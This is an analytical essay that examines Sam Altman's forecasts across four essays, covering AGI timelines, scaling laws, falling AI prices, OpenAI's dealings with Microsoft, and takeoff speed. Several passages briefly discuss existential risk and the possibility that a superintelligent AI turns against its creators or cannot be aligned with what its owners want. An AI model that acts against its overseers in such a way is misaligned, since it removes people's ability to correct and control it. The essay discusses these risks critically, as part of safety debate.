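# Sam Altman's AI forecasts from "The Intelligence Age" to "The Gentle Singularity"

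## What did "The Intelligence Age" predict in September 2024?

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. He and a small group of researchers announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a laboratory that would try to build AI as capable as people and make it benefit everyone. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the company famous, and Altman's predictions about AI have regularly made the news since.

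Between September 2024 and June 2025, Altman published four essays about how soon very capable AI would arrive and what it would bring: "The Intelligence Age" (23 September 2024), "Reflections" (6 January 2025), "Three Observations" (9 February 2025) and "The Gentle Singularity" (10 June 2025). Many reporters took headlines from the first essay the week it came out, including Morris (2024) in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*.

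### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as people across many fields. OpenAI's charter defines it in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Altman (2025) has fairly called AGI "a weakly defined term". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual task. The gap between the two is wide. ADM+S's *What is AI superintelligence?* recommends a scale by Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google, which ranks AI performance in six levels: no AI, emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman.

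Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. A scaling law is an observed pattern in which a model's prediction error falls predictably as compute and data grow. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

The remaining terms concern speed. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts years or decades, and a fast one lasts months or less. A singularity is a point or period when AI-driven change becomes too fast to predict from past experience. Altman uses all of these terms in *The Gentle Singularity* and declares that takeoff has started, but in September 2024 he was still writing about something in the future.

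### The forecast of 2023

Altman had given a rough date for superintelligence before. In May 2023, he wrote *Governance of superintelligence* with two other OpenAI co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They thought it "conceivable" that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations of the day.

Most of that post was about control. The three men wanted the leading developers to coordinate, perhaps by agreeing to limit how much the most advanced systems could improve each year. They expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect and restrict any project above a threshold of capability or compute. They said that how to make a superintelligence technically safe was an open research question. They wanted these measures because of existential risk,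 the possibility that the technology destroys humanity or its future. They did not propose stopping development, because they thought that would require something like global surveillance and might fail even then.

### The argument of the essay

Altman (2024), in *The Intelligence Age*, bases his forecast on three claims: "deep learning worked", it improves predictably with scale, and people are giving it more and more resources. Deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, trains a network with many layers of adjustable numbers on examples, shifting each number slightly whenever the network's output is wrong. Altman describes it as an algorithm that can learn any distribution of data, then corrects this to the underlying rules that produce the data. In a widely quoted sentence, he concludes that superintelligence is possible "in a few thousand days (!)". He adds that "it may take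 longer", but he is confident of getting there.

Altman expected prosperity to follow on a scale that he thought nobody could yet describe. Each person would have a team of virtual experts. "Astounding triumphs" such as repairing the climate, establishing a space colony and discovering all of physics would eventually become commonplace. He also predicted that "we will solve the remaining problems" that stand in the way.

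Altman's forecast depends on the world building enough infrastructure. Otherwise, he warns, AI will be "a very limited resource that wars get fought over" and mostly a tool for the rich. His reasoning is that when compute is scarce, its price rises, wealthy buyers outbid the rest, and governments start to treat it as they treat oil. His remedy is more chips and more energy. He has since repeated the argument. According to Moneywise, he told a BlackRock summit that if OpenAI cannot build enough compute, it either runs out of AI to sell or "the price gets really high".

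Fast Company Middle East objected that AI seems more likely to concentrate intelligence among those with the resources and skill to apply it. Altman's remedy, abundant compute, addresses only part of this objection. It lowers the price of using AI but doesn't settle who owns the data centres and models, and those owners gain power as more data centres are built.

Altman predicted significant change in labour markets, both good and bad, but he thought most jobs would change more slowly than people expect and had "no fear that we'll run out of things to do". He wrote that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter. He sounded less sure in March 2026. Speaking about how the balance between labour and capital changes once people struggle to outwork a GPU, the type of chip that runs AI, he said, "I don't think anyone knows what to do," as quoted by Fortune (2026).

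Harm to the labour market is also the only example of harm that the essay discusses. Altman concedes that the story will not be entirely positive, but, as Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* pointed out, he does not address the fear that a superintelligent AI could turn against its creators. This omission is a bigger change than any in his predicted dates, because sixteen months earlier he had signed a post that gave this kind of danger as the reason for an international inspectorate.

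### Does scale lead to superintelligence?

The weak joint in the argument is between the second step and the conclusion. A scaling law usually has a form like L = L₀ + a·C^(−b), where L is the model's prediction error, C is compute, L₀ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to measurements. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the removable part of the error by the same proportion. With b at 0.05, for illustration, the cut is about 11 percent. So the improvement is predictable, but every further step costs ten times as much as the one before. (Altman turned this into a formula about intelligence itself in "Three Observations".)

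The equation gives a model's error in predicting text, and nobody can tell from it how low that error must be before a model can design a drug or run a company. A more fundamental problem is that a model that predicts human writing perfectly has learned to produce what humans would write, including their mistakes, and it is not obvious why that should lead to something far more capable than humans. Many technical people held a version of this view in 2024. Axios described a significant number who thought OpenAI's approach would not be enough by itself and that AI would need different kinds of machine learning.

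A model trained on human writing could surpass people in two ways. First, to predict the next line of a proof well, a model has to capture some of the mathematics that produced it, which is what Altman means by learning the rules behind the data. A model that did this for the writing of every kind of expert would have greater breadth than any person. Second, and more importantly, developers can also train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and reward it for being right, so that its ability isn't limited by what people have written. OpenAI had released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, less than two weeks before the essay.

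Results since then suggest that learning from human text does not trap a model at human level, at least where answers can be checked. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell lists AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and its help with long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (December 2025), Altman wrote that the company had an AI able to beat most of the smartest people at the hardest intellectual competitions. It is less clear how much this vindicates the essay. Sceptics had said that scale would need help from other methods, and training on checkable problems is arguably one, though it still uses deep learning and improves with compute. Most of the triumphs Altman promised are also in fields where checking an answer requires running an experiment, building a factory or observing the weather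 for decades.

### How long is a few thousand days?

Counting from 23 September 2024 gives these dates.

| Days after the essay | Date | |
|---|---|---|
| 804 | 6 December 2026 | |
| 2,000 | 16 March 2030 | lowest plausible reading of "a few thousand" |
| 3,000 | 10 December 2032 | |
| 3,163 | 22 May 2033 | end of the ten years in the 2023 post |
| 4,000 | 6 September 2035 | |
| 5,000 | 2 June 2038 | |

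In *An AI Call to Arms*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler takes "a few thousand days" to mean at least 3,000, strictly speaking, and notes that anything short of 10,000 days, which would run to February 2052, arguably fits. That is a stretch, but it shows how vague the phrase is. Fewer than 1,000 days had passed by 6 December 2026, so the forecast's deadline had not yet arrived on any reading.

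The essay's timeline is not clearly shorter than the one in the 2023 post, although many readers took it as a dramatic shortening. Three thousand days would end about five months before the 2023 post's ten-year window closes. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter on AI, picked 4,000 days, called that ten years and concluded that Altman was repeating himself, but 4,000 days is nearly eleven years and would end more than two years after that window closes. The forecast can therefore be read as shorter than the earlier one, the same or longer, depending on how many days the reader assumes.

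The targets also differ. The 2023 milestone was AI that exceeds experts in most domains. The same post defined superintelligence as "dramatically more capable than even AGI", which sounds like a higher bar. If Altman had that bar in mind in 2024, then fitting it into roughly the same window was a bolder forecast, but he didn't define superintelligence in the essay. A year later, he told the newspaper Die Welt that AI that makes scientific discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own" would start to feel like superintelligence, and he thought this would become very plausible in another couple of years, according to Fortune (2025). That definition is easier to meet, because a system could make such discoveries in chemistry and still be poor at many other things.

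The forecast did become more confident. In 2023 the outcome was "conceivable", while in 2024 it was "possible" by a vague date and, in Altman's view, sure to come eventually. Neither statement includes a probability, and a claim that something is possible within a period is not proved false if it doesn't happen in that time. The only firm commitment, that superintelligence will arrive, has no deadline.

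### Was it a sales pitch?

The essay's timing invited suspicion because OpenAI was raising money when it appeared. Nine days later, OpenAI's *New funding to scale the benefits of AI* (2024) announced that the company had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, including the new money. O'Brien (2024) reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in fresh funding* that Thrive Capital led the round and that Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank joined it, and ranked it among the biggest in American history. Fortune (2024) calculated that investors were paying about 13 times the revenue OpenAI projected for the following year, compared with 5.3 times for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Investors paying that price were betting on the future, which Altman's essay had just described in very favorable terms.

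In *It's Time to Stop Taking Sam Altman at His Word*, a 2024 article for The Atlantic, David Karpf argued that OpenAI's main product is stories. He compared Altman's essay to earlier promotion of the dot-com boom, nanotechnology and cryptocurrency, and argued that such stories keep regulators from acting while investors build empires. Grady Booch, a computer scientist quoted by BGR, complained that AI hype serves only to "inflate valuations" and distract from real work. Karpf also thought the technology appeared to have plateaued for most people, a claim that has aged badly.

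OpenAI hardly needed the essay to fill its funding round, which weakens the charge that Altman wrote it to attract investors. The Algorithmic Bridge pointed out that the company already had more willing investors than it needed and was reportedly asking each for at least $250 million. The essay might still have helped justify the price.

The link to data centres is much better documented. Altman attended a White House meeting on AI infrastructure in mid-September (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI reportedly wants to build 5-gigawatt data centers*). According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI pitched US on unprecedented data centre buildout* (2024), a Bloomberg report, OpenAI then gave officials a document on the benefits of data centres that would each draw 5 gigawatts, about the output of five nuclear reactors. Joe Dominguez, head of the nuclear operator Constellation Energy, had heard talk of five to seven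 such centres and doubted that building them was feasible. The essay, which warned about scarce compute, came out within days of these events. Within two months, OpenAI was using it as lobbying material. The company's November infrastructure blueprint for the United States (OpenAI, 2024) asked for faster permits, new transmission lines and government commitments to buy energy, and it quoted Altman's line that "compute, energy, and human will" pave the path to the Intelligence Age.

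Altman's commercial motive weakens the forecast as testimony, but it doesn't show that the forecast is false. If he would have published the same words whether or not he believed them, then his publishing them is no evidence either way. The better evidence would be the scaling results and the views of people with less at stake, which may support a long timeline or a short one.

Some kinds of evidence could help show whether Altman believes his forecasts or is using them to sell. The best would be private documents showing what he told his board or his engineers when he had nothing to gain from optimism. Consistency with what he said before the money arrived also counts, and his record there is fairly good. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, which is otherwise critical of him, acknowledges that he spent a decade warning about AI and that his predictions "look increasingly prescient".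 Statements that hurt OpenAI's commercial interests, or a forecast that he lengthened after bad results, would count for more than statements that help the company.

OpenAI's compute commitments, which Moneywise puts at roughly $600 billion through 2030, are weaker evidence than they seem that Altman believes his forecasts. A large part of such money comes from investors and lenders, and heavy demand for ordinary AI products would be enough to justify the build-out. In September 2025, Altman said the data centres then under construction would not be enough to serve even ChatGPT.

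Altman's belief and salesmanship may not be separable. O'Reilly (2026), in *Sam Altman isn’t another bullshit artist*, a hostile column in the New Statesman, draws on a New Yorker investigation based on interviews with more than a hundred people who know Altman, some of them bitter rivals. One possibility O'Reilly takes from it is that Altman convinces himself each time. If so, proof that he is sincere would be little evidence that he is accurate, and the forecasts would have to be judged by checking the ones that have come due.

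## What changed in "Reflections" and "Three Observations" in early 2025?

On 6 January 2025, Altman wrote in *Reflections* that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Most of the post is about OpenAI's past, including how ChatGPT grew to more than 300 million weekly users and how the board fired him on a video call in November 2023. The predictions take up a few paragraphs near the end.

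### Knowing how to build AGI

Altman's boldest claim was that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He doesn't describe the method, but the post opens with OpenAI's move to models that do "complex reasoning", so he presumably meant more training of the kind that produced o1. If "traditionally" refers to the definition in OpenAI's charter, he was confident that OpenAI knew how to build systems that outperform people at most paid work. He added that OpenAI was starting to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence, with which "we can do anything else". Time pointed out that OpenAI had earlier stressed that its mission was to build AGI, not superintelligence.

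In a Bloomberg interview published the same day, Altman gave a date for AGI, which the post had not done. He said it "will probably get developed during this president's term", meaning Donald Trump's, which ends in January 2029. That fits his "few thousand days" for superintelligence, since 3,000 days would leave almost four years between the two. He had told an audience in December that the world would go on much as before when AGI arrived, with "a long continuation" from there to superintelligence. He also admitted to Bloomberg that an earlier date for AGI, 2025, had been "totally random". Parmy Olson argued in *Be Wary Of Sam Altman's AI Doublespeak* (2025), a Bloomberg column carried by NDTV, that such admissions make his next guess sound more credible than it is.

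Two weeks later, on 20 January, Altman responded to a rumour that OpenAI had already built AGI. Teasers from OpenAI's staff had encouraged the rumour, as had the writer Gwern Branwen's theory that its models could soon automate AI research. Altman posted that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month, and he told people to cut their expectations "100x" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*). This doesn't contradict *Reflections*, because OpenAI could know how to build AGI without having built it. But three days earlier Noam Brown, a leading OpenAI researcher, had written that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain", which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI knowing how to build AGI.

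### The case for gradual release

Altman also wrote in *Reflections* that the best way to make an AI system safe is to release it gradually, so that society can adapt and developers can learn from real use. He went further with Bloomberg, saying that "the only way" to deal with the risks was to "ship product and learn".

The argument for gradual release is good for faults that show up in use and that a company can repair afterwards, but much weaker for a system whose first serious failure might be irreversible. That danger was the reason for the inspectorate Altman had proposed in 2023. OpenAI had written that it did not know how to reliably steer superhuman AI. According to Time, it disbanded the team working on that problem the year before Altman announced the turn to superintelligence. A company with products to sell would also release them gradually anyway.

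In *Three Observations*, published on 9 February 2025, Altman leaned further towards openness. He expected OpenAI to give people more control over the technology, including by open-sourcing more, and accepted that this would mean trade-offs with safety. The other likely path he saw was authoritarian governments using AI for mass surveillance.

### Did agents change what companies produced?

The first half of the agents forecast is easy to accept, since OpenAI was starting to roll out agents by February and businesses paid for them. The second half, "materially change the output of companies", is harder to judge because most of the available figures measure companies' spending rather than their output.

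Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform. In September 2026, the top 1 percent of firms on Ramp were spending about $7,200 per employee per month on AI, or $86,400 a year. Few companies would spend that much without expecting a return. But these firms account for about 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, so their experience is a poor guide to the typical company.

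Companies also seem to have struggled to measure the return. In the spring of 2026, some tracked how many tokens their staff used. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and developers bill by the number used. Amazon and Meta had leaderboards that ranked staff by token use, which they shut down in May. A firm that could see what agents added to its output would have little reason to rank people this way. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September that she would like business customers to pay only for completed work, which would tie revenue much more closely to output.

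Altman's forecast that agents may change companies' output in 2025 is unconfirmed. The spending makes it likely that agents had changed output at some firms by 2026, but that is later and narrower than what he described. A proper test would compare firms that adopted agents early with similar firms that did not. Even that test could not prove him wrong, because he said only that the change "may" happen. In February he also predicted that people would mostly spend their time in 2025 as they had in 2024.

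### What AGI meant, and what it was worth to Microsoft

Altman used at least two looser definitions of AGI within five weeks. He told Bloomberg that many people would call an AI "AGI-ish" if they could hire it as a remote employee and it was a great software engineer. Keegan (2025), in *Altman*, a report on the interview, read this as an admission that Altman was moving the goalposts. In *Three Observations*, he called AGI a weakly defined term and took it to mean, roughly, a system that handles "increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". This is a lower bar than the charter's because it doesn't require high autonomy, and the system only has to match humans in many fields rather than outperform them at most economically valuable work.

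In August 2025, CNBC asked Altman whether GPT-5, OpenAI's new model, brought AGI closer. He answered that AGI is "not a super useful term" because companies and individuals define it differently (Newsio, 2025). That complaint is fair, but seven months earlier he had expressed confidence about building AGI.

The definition of AGI was worth billions of dollars to Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and, under their contract, would lose access to OpenAI's models once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces how the companies handled this. According to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024, they had agreed in 2023 that AGI would exist only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum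 profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The same outlet reported that the declaration was at the "reasonable discretion" of OpenAI's board. OpenAI could therefore be close to AGI as its charter defines it but far from AGI as the contract did, since it did not expect its first profit until 2029. This explains an odd footnote in *Three Observations*, in which Altman wrote that his use of "AGI" was not meant to alter or interpret the terms of the relationship with Microsoft.

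In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to terms that made a declaration of AGI much less consequential. Under the new agreement, described by OpenAI (2025), an independent expert panel would have to verify any such declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. A verified declaration would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue, and its rights to confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030.

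In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive and that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap. Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied. Lockwood records Altman saying in August that OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. When he said this, the payments no longer depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

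### The restructuring and Stargate

Altman wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI's founders had no idea they would need "such a crazy amount of capital". In December 2024 the company had announced a plan to raise it more easily by becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally required to weigh a public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The plan would have ended the business's control by the nonprofit whose board had fired Altman. *Reflections* calls the firing "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people", including Altman himself.

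His forecasts supported the plan because OpenAI would need money fast if AGI was only a few years off. They also undercut it, because the nonprofit existed to keep AGI directed toward the public's benefit, and its control would matter most when AGI was close. Critics and regulators pressed the second point. In May 2025 OpenAI gave up full conversion and left the nonprofit in control, according to Creative Collaboration's *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* (2025). Keegan reported that OpenAI still needed Microsoft's consent to the modified plan by the end of the year to secure $20 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank. The October agreement settled this and left Microsoft with about 27 percent of the new company, a stake valued at roughly $135 billion.

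On 21 January 2025, the day after his "100x" post, Altman stood beside Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI. He told followers that week that he had "changed his perspective" on Trump (Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman has ‘changed his perspective’ on Trump*). According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider the same month. This made it easier for OpenAI to build with other companies. By August, Altman was talking about spending trillions (Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

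*Three Observations* came out 19 days after the Stargate announcement. It contains Altman's economic argument for spending on this scale, in three claims.

### Intelligence as a logarithm

Altman's first claim is that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". If so, each further gain of the same size requires multiplying spending by the same factor. Going from $1 billion to $10 billion would add about as much intelligence as going from $10 billion to $100 billion.

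The formula follows from the scaling law L = L₀ + a·C^(−b) if intelligence is defined as the negative logarithm of the removable error, L − L₀. Taking logarithms gives I = b ln C plus a constant, so b in the scaling law corresponds to a in Altman's formula. The scaling law is based on measurement, but this definition of intelligence is a choice.

Test scores give the formula some support. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses a chart that OpenAI published with o1. On a mathematics competition, a hundredfold increase in the compute used to answer raised the score from around 20 percent to around 80, and a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning (training by reward) raised it from around 33 to 66. Epoch cautions that the chart has few points and no numbers on its compute axis. Epoch also estimates that the compute used to train leading language models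 has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the top score on its capability index has risen about 14 points a year since late 2024. A logarithmic formula predicts steady gains when compute multiplies at a steady rate, but better algorithms also contributed, so this is not a clean test. Altman's further statement that "arbitrary amounts of money" appear to buy predictable gains extrapolates beyond what anyone has spent.

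### Do prices fall tenfold a year?

Altman's second claim, the easiest to check, is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. He compared this with Moore's law, the older trend in computer chips, which was a doubling every 18 months. As evidence, he cited a roughly 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024.

These numbers don't agree. A tenfold fall each year gives 10^(16/12), or about a 21-fold fall, over the 16 months from March 2023 to July 2024. A 150-fold fall in that time would be about 43-fold a year. The list prices explain the mismatch. They come from OpenAI's *GPT-4* page, VentureBeat (for GPT-4o), and OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024).

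| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Fall from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $30 | $60 | |
| GPT-4o, July 2024 | $5 | $15 | 6-fold input, 4-fold output |
| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | $0.15 | $0.60 | 200-fold input, 100-fold output |

GPT-4o was far less than 150 times cheaper than GPT-4. Even the most expensive GPT-4, a version for long documents that Microsoft listed at $60 per million input tokens and $120 per million output tokens, cost only 12 and 8 times as much as GPT-4o. But a customer with four input tokens for every output token would have paid exactly 150 times less for GPT-4o mini than for GPT-4. Altman most likely meant mini and named the wrong model. Whether mini offered the same "given level" of AI is debatable. OpenAI reported that people preferred it to GPT-4 in chat, which is a narrower test than being as capable.

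Altman's general rate, a tenfold fall in price each year, has held up better than his example. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI, had already estimated the same rate. In 2025, Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year across six benchmarks, depending on the level of performance. But price per token can mislead, because reasoning models use many more tokens per answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured the cost of running a whole benchmark at a fixed score. Among the most cost-effective models, that cost fell about 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Epoch's 2026 article gives the same range, "very roughly", so Altman's figure is at the top of the best later estimates.

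The price of the best available AI has not shown the same decline. Gundlach and colleagues found that running frontier models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models grew and reasoned for longer. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices for cheap models halve about every 1.1 years, while flagship prices show no clear trend. The cheap-model prices fall more slowly than tenfold a year partly because Du tracks prices by tier, and the models in each tier keep improving.

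The exact rate matters for another of Altman's forecasts, that anyone in 2035 should be able to command the intellectual capacity of everyone in 2025. If prices fall tenfold a year for ten years, AI becomes ten billion times cheaper. The world has about eight billion people, so the forecast looks like a ten-year extrapolation of his price trend. At fivefold a year, AI would become only about ten million times cheaper, which falls short of the forecast by a factor of about a thousand.

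### Is there no reason for investment to stop?

Altman's third claim is that the "socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential", so he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

Suppose first that value is merely exponential in intelligence, V = exp(I). Substituting I = a ln R gives V = R^a. Spending 1% more then raises value by about a%, regardless of how much has already been spent. If a is 0.5, spending 100 times as much yields only 10 times the value, and eventually another dollar isn't worth spending.

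If V = exp(I^p) with p greater than 1, the percentage return becomes p·a^p·(ln R)^(p−1), which rises with R. For example, with a = 0.3 and p = 2, an extra 1 percent of spending adds 0.41 percent to value at ten times some baseline, 0.83 percent at a hundred times and 1.24 percent at a thousand times. Once the gain exceeds 1 percent, doubling the spending more than doubles the value, which is a strong reason to keep spending.

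Everything therefore depends on p, and Altman offers no data for it. The idea isn't absurd, because an AI that can finish a whole project may be worth far more than one that gets 90 percent of the way and needs an engineer to finish. But intelligence has no natural unit, so someone could redefine I as I^p and make value exponential again, though the first claim would then lose its simple logarithm. Researchers could test how value responds to spending, which the first two claims don't settle.

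AI might be very valuable to society without earning enough to pay for the data centres. Altman compared it to the transistor, whose gains spread so widely that people hardly think about transistor companies. He also worried more than he had in September about how the gains would be shared. He wrote that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up" and was open to giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget".

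Investors need AI sellers to keep enough of the value. If the price of a token falls tenfold, use has to grow more than tenfold for revenue to rise. Ramp's figures for August 2026 suggest use is growing, but not that fast. The heaviest spenders cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10 percent in a month when prices fell by more than 20 percent. If they paid typical prices, they were using more tokens for less money. Part of the fall in prices came from customers switching to cheaper models. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, called the trend a "crack in the AI thesis", and Morgan Stanley has warned that up to $300 billion of bonds for data centres could be vulnerable if token prices don't keep up.

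## Why does "The Gentle Singularity" say takeoff has begun but will feel gradual?

Altman opened "The Gentle Singularity", published on 10 June 2025, by writing, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Nothing that crosses a black hole's event horizon can return, so he meant that the change was already irreversible. Yet he expected it to feel "impressive but manageable" to the people living through it.

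He wrote that agents that do "real cognitive work" had arrived in 2025, that systems that can figure out novel insights would "likely" follow in 2026, and that robots that can do tasks in the real world "may" follow in 2027. He expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. By 2035, he wrote, the world might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next.

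In "The Gentle Singularity," Altman called humanity "close to building" superintelligence but gave no date. This is more confident than the "a few thousand days" of "The Intelligence Age," and harder to check.

### Three loops

Altman thought takeoff had started because AI was beginning to help researchers produce better AI, by finding better algorithms or new computing hardware. This is the first of three self-reinforcing loops in the essay. He called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and conceded that it isn't the same as an AI rewriting its own code with nobody involved.

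In another loop, AI earns revenue that pays for data centres, which run more AI. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) makes a similar financial case, in which cheaper AI makes more work worth doing, and wider use brings in revenue and information about demand. The loop continues only if customers' spending holds up as prices fall, and Ramp's figures cast some doubt on that.

In the last loop, machines build more machines. Altman supposes that people build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and that these robots then mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots, chip plants and data centres. He expects the cost of AI to fall eventually to near the cost of electricity. By his figure, an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, so at ten cents per kilowatt-hour a dollar buys the electricity for about 29,000 queries. Most of the remaining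 cost is for chips and buildings, which the robots could reduce.

A robot fleet that doubles itself every year grows exponentially at a steady rate, and so do profits reinvested at a steady return. Research may not grow at a steady rate, because better AI could shorten the wait for the next improvement. Whether the singularity is gentle depends mostly on how strong that effect is.

### Why Altman expects it to feel gradual

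Altman thinks takeoff will feel gradual partly because people get used to things. They were amazed that AI could write a beautiful paragraph and soon wondered when it would write a beautiful novel. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear but people to find new things to do, as they did after the industrial revolution. A subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago, he says, would think many of today's jobs were fake. He also argues that people have a lasting advantage over machines because humans are "hard-wired to care about other people".

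Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, responded to the essay almost line by line and objected to most of this. Altman wrote that in the 2030s people would still love their families and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz replied that people did these things in 1000 BCE too, so Altman was predicting little more than that people will be alive. He also pointed out that nobody adapts to something that kills them, or learns to compete with something sufficiently more capable.

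Mowshowitz argues that earlier machines were tools, and people moved on to work the tools couldn't do, but an AI that is better at everything would take the new jobs as well. He compares this with chess, where for a short time a human and a computer together could beat a computer alone, until the human added nothing. Chess also partly supports Altman, because people still play and watch human chess, and Mowshowitz accepts that some activities only count if a human does them. Neither man shows whether there would be enough paid work of that kind for everyone.

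A more sympathetic reading is that Altman thought the change would be enormous but would feel gradual. He wrote that the 2030s would probably be "wildly different from any time that has come before". He also asked readers to compare how "something close to AGI by 2025" would have sounded in 2020 with what those five years were actually like. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, OpenAI had come to a similar view and now expected AGI to emerge through steady improvements rather than in a single dramatic moment.

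I take this to be the best version of the essay's case, but Mowshowitz has a good answer to it.

Altman wrote that the world doesn't become strange when people are close to building something, only once they build it. People would see a calm 2025 early in either a gentle or a violent takeoff.

### When a smooth curve runs away

Altman's remaining argument is that progress follows an exponential curve, which "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". His description of the curve is right if capability A grows at a constant rate g, so that A(t) = A₀e^(gt). Capability s years from now is then e^(gs) times what it is today, whatever today's date is. If A doubles every year, people in any year can look ahead to 32 times as much capability in five years and back to a thirty-second as much five years ago, so the steep part always appears to be ahead of them.

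But the research loop may raise the growth rate itself. A simple model is dA/dt = cA^(1+e), where c is a positive constant and e measures how strongly progress feeds on itself. When e is zero, growth is exponential. When e is greater than zero, the solution is A(t) = A₀(1 − t/T)^(−1/e), with T = 1/(e·c·A₀^e). This curve is also smooth until time T, when it reaches infinity.

If e = 0.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, each later doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, so the next four take 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, less than one US presidential term. If every doubling took 12 months, the same period would bring roughly an elevenfold increase. No real quantity becomes infinite, because chips, electricity or time for experiments would run short first. But growth can be smooth and still be too fast for any institution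 that needs years to respond.

Altman's argument that takeoff will feel gradual depends on the rate of progress staying the same, but in his own example it changes. He imagines AI doing a decade's worth of research "in a year, or a month", which is a tenfold or 120-fold speed-up. If capability had been doubling every year and kept pace with research, it would now double every five weeks or every three days. Altman says only that the rate of progress would "obviously be quite different".

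OpenAI's earlier position was closer to a runaway takeoff. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, the company expected that even a transition that started slowly would happen "pretty quickly in the final stages". It favored aiming for a slower takeoff because that would be "easier to make safe", and thought developers might need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

According to the Alignment Forum's copy of the post, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, AGI could come soon or late, and the takeoff after it could be slow or fast. Many at OpenAI thought an early start and a slow takeoff would be safest, because starting early would leave less of a "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly put to use. In "The Gentle Singularity", published in June 2025, Altman predicted the slow takeoff that OpenAI had earlier hoped to bring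 about, but he proposed nothing that would slow it down.

### Alignment first, then access

Altman proposed that developers first solve the alignment problem, which he defined as being able to "robustly guarantee" that AI systems act towards what people collectively want over the long term. Then they should make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. This order makes sense because, as Altman warned, a small misalignment across hundreds of millions of users could do a great deal of harm. But he offered no test for when alignment is solved, and OpenAI was already releasing each new model to those users.

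Mowshowitz complained that "solve the alignment problem" names a task but gives no method. He also saw a conflict between the two steps, because an AI that acts on what everyone collectively wants must sometimes refuse its user. Altman's answer is that society should set broad bounds and leave users free within them, as OpenAI had also proposed in 2023. This resolves the conflict in principle but leaves open who sets the bounds.

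Mowshowitz also quotes an argument about Altman's example of misaligned AI, the social media feed that keeps people scrolling against their long-term interests. Eli Lifland was most concerned that developers might be unable to align a superintelligence with any goal at all. Jeffrey Ladish replied that aligning it with a long-term goal already includes that ability, so Altman had the right goal, even if he was "wildly optimistic" about achieving it. Ladish is right about the definition, but the example makes the problem look easier than it is, because a feed does what its owner wants and a superintelligence might not.

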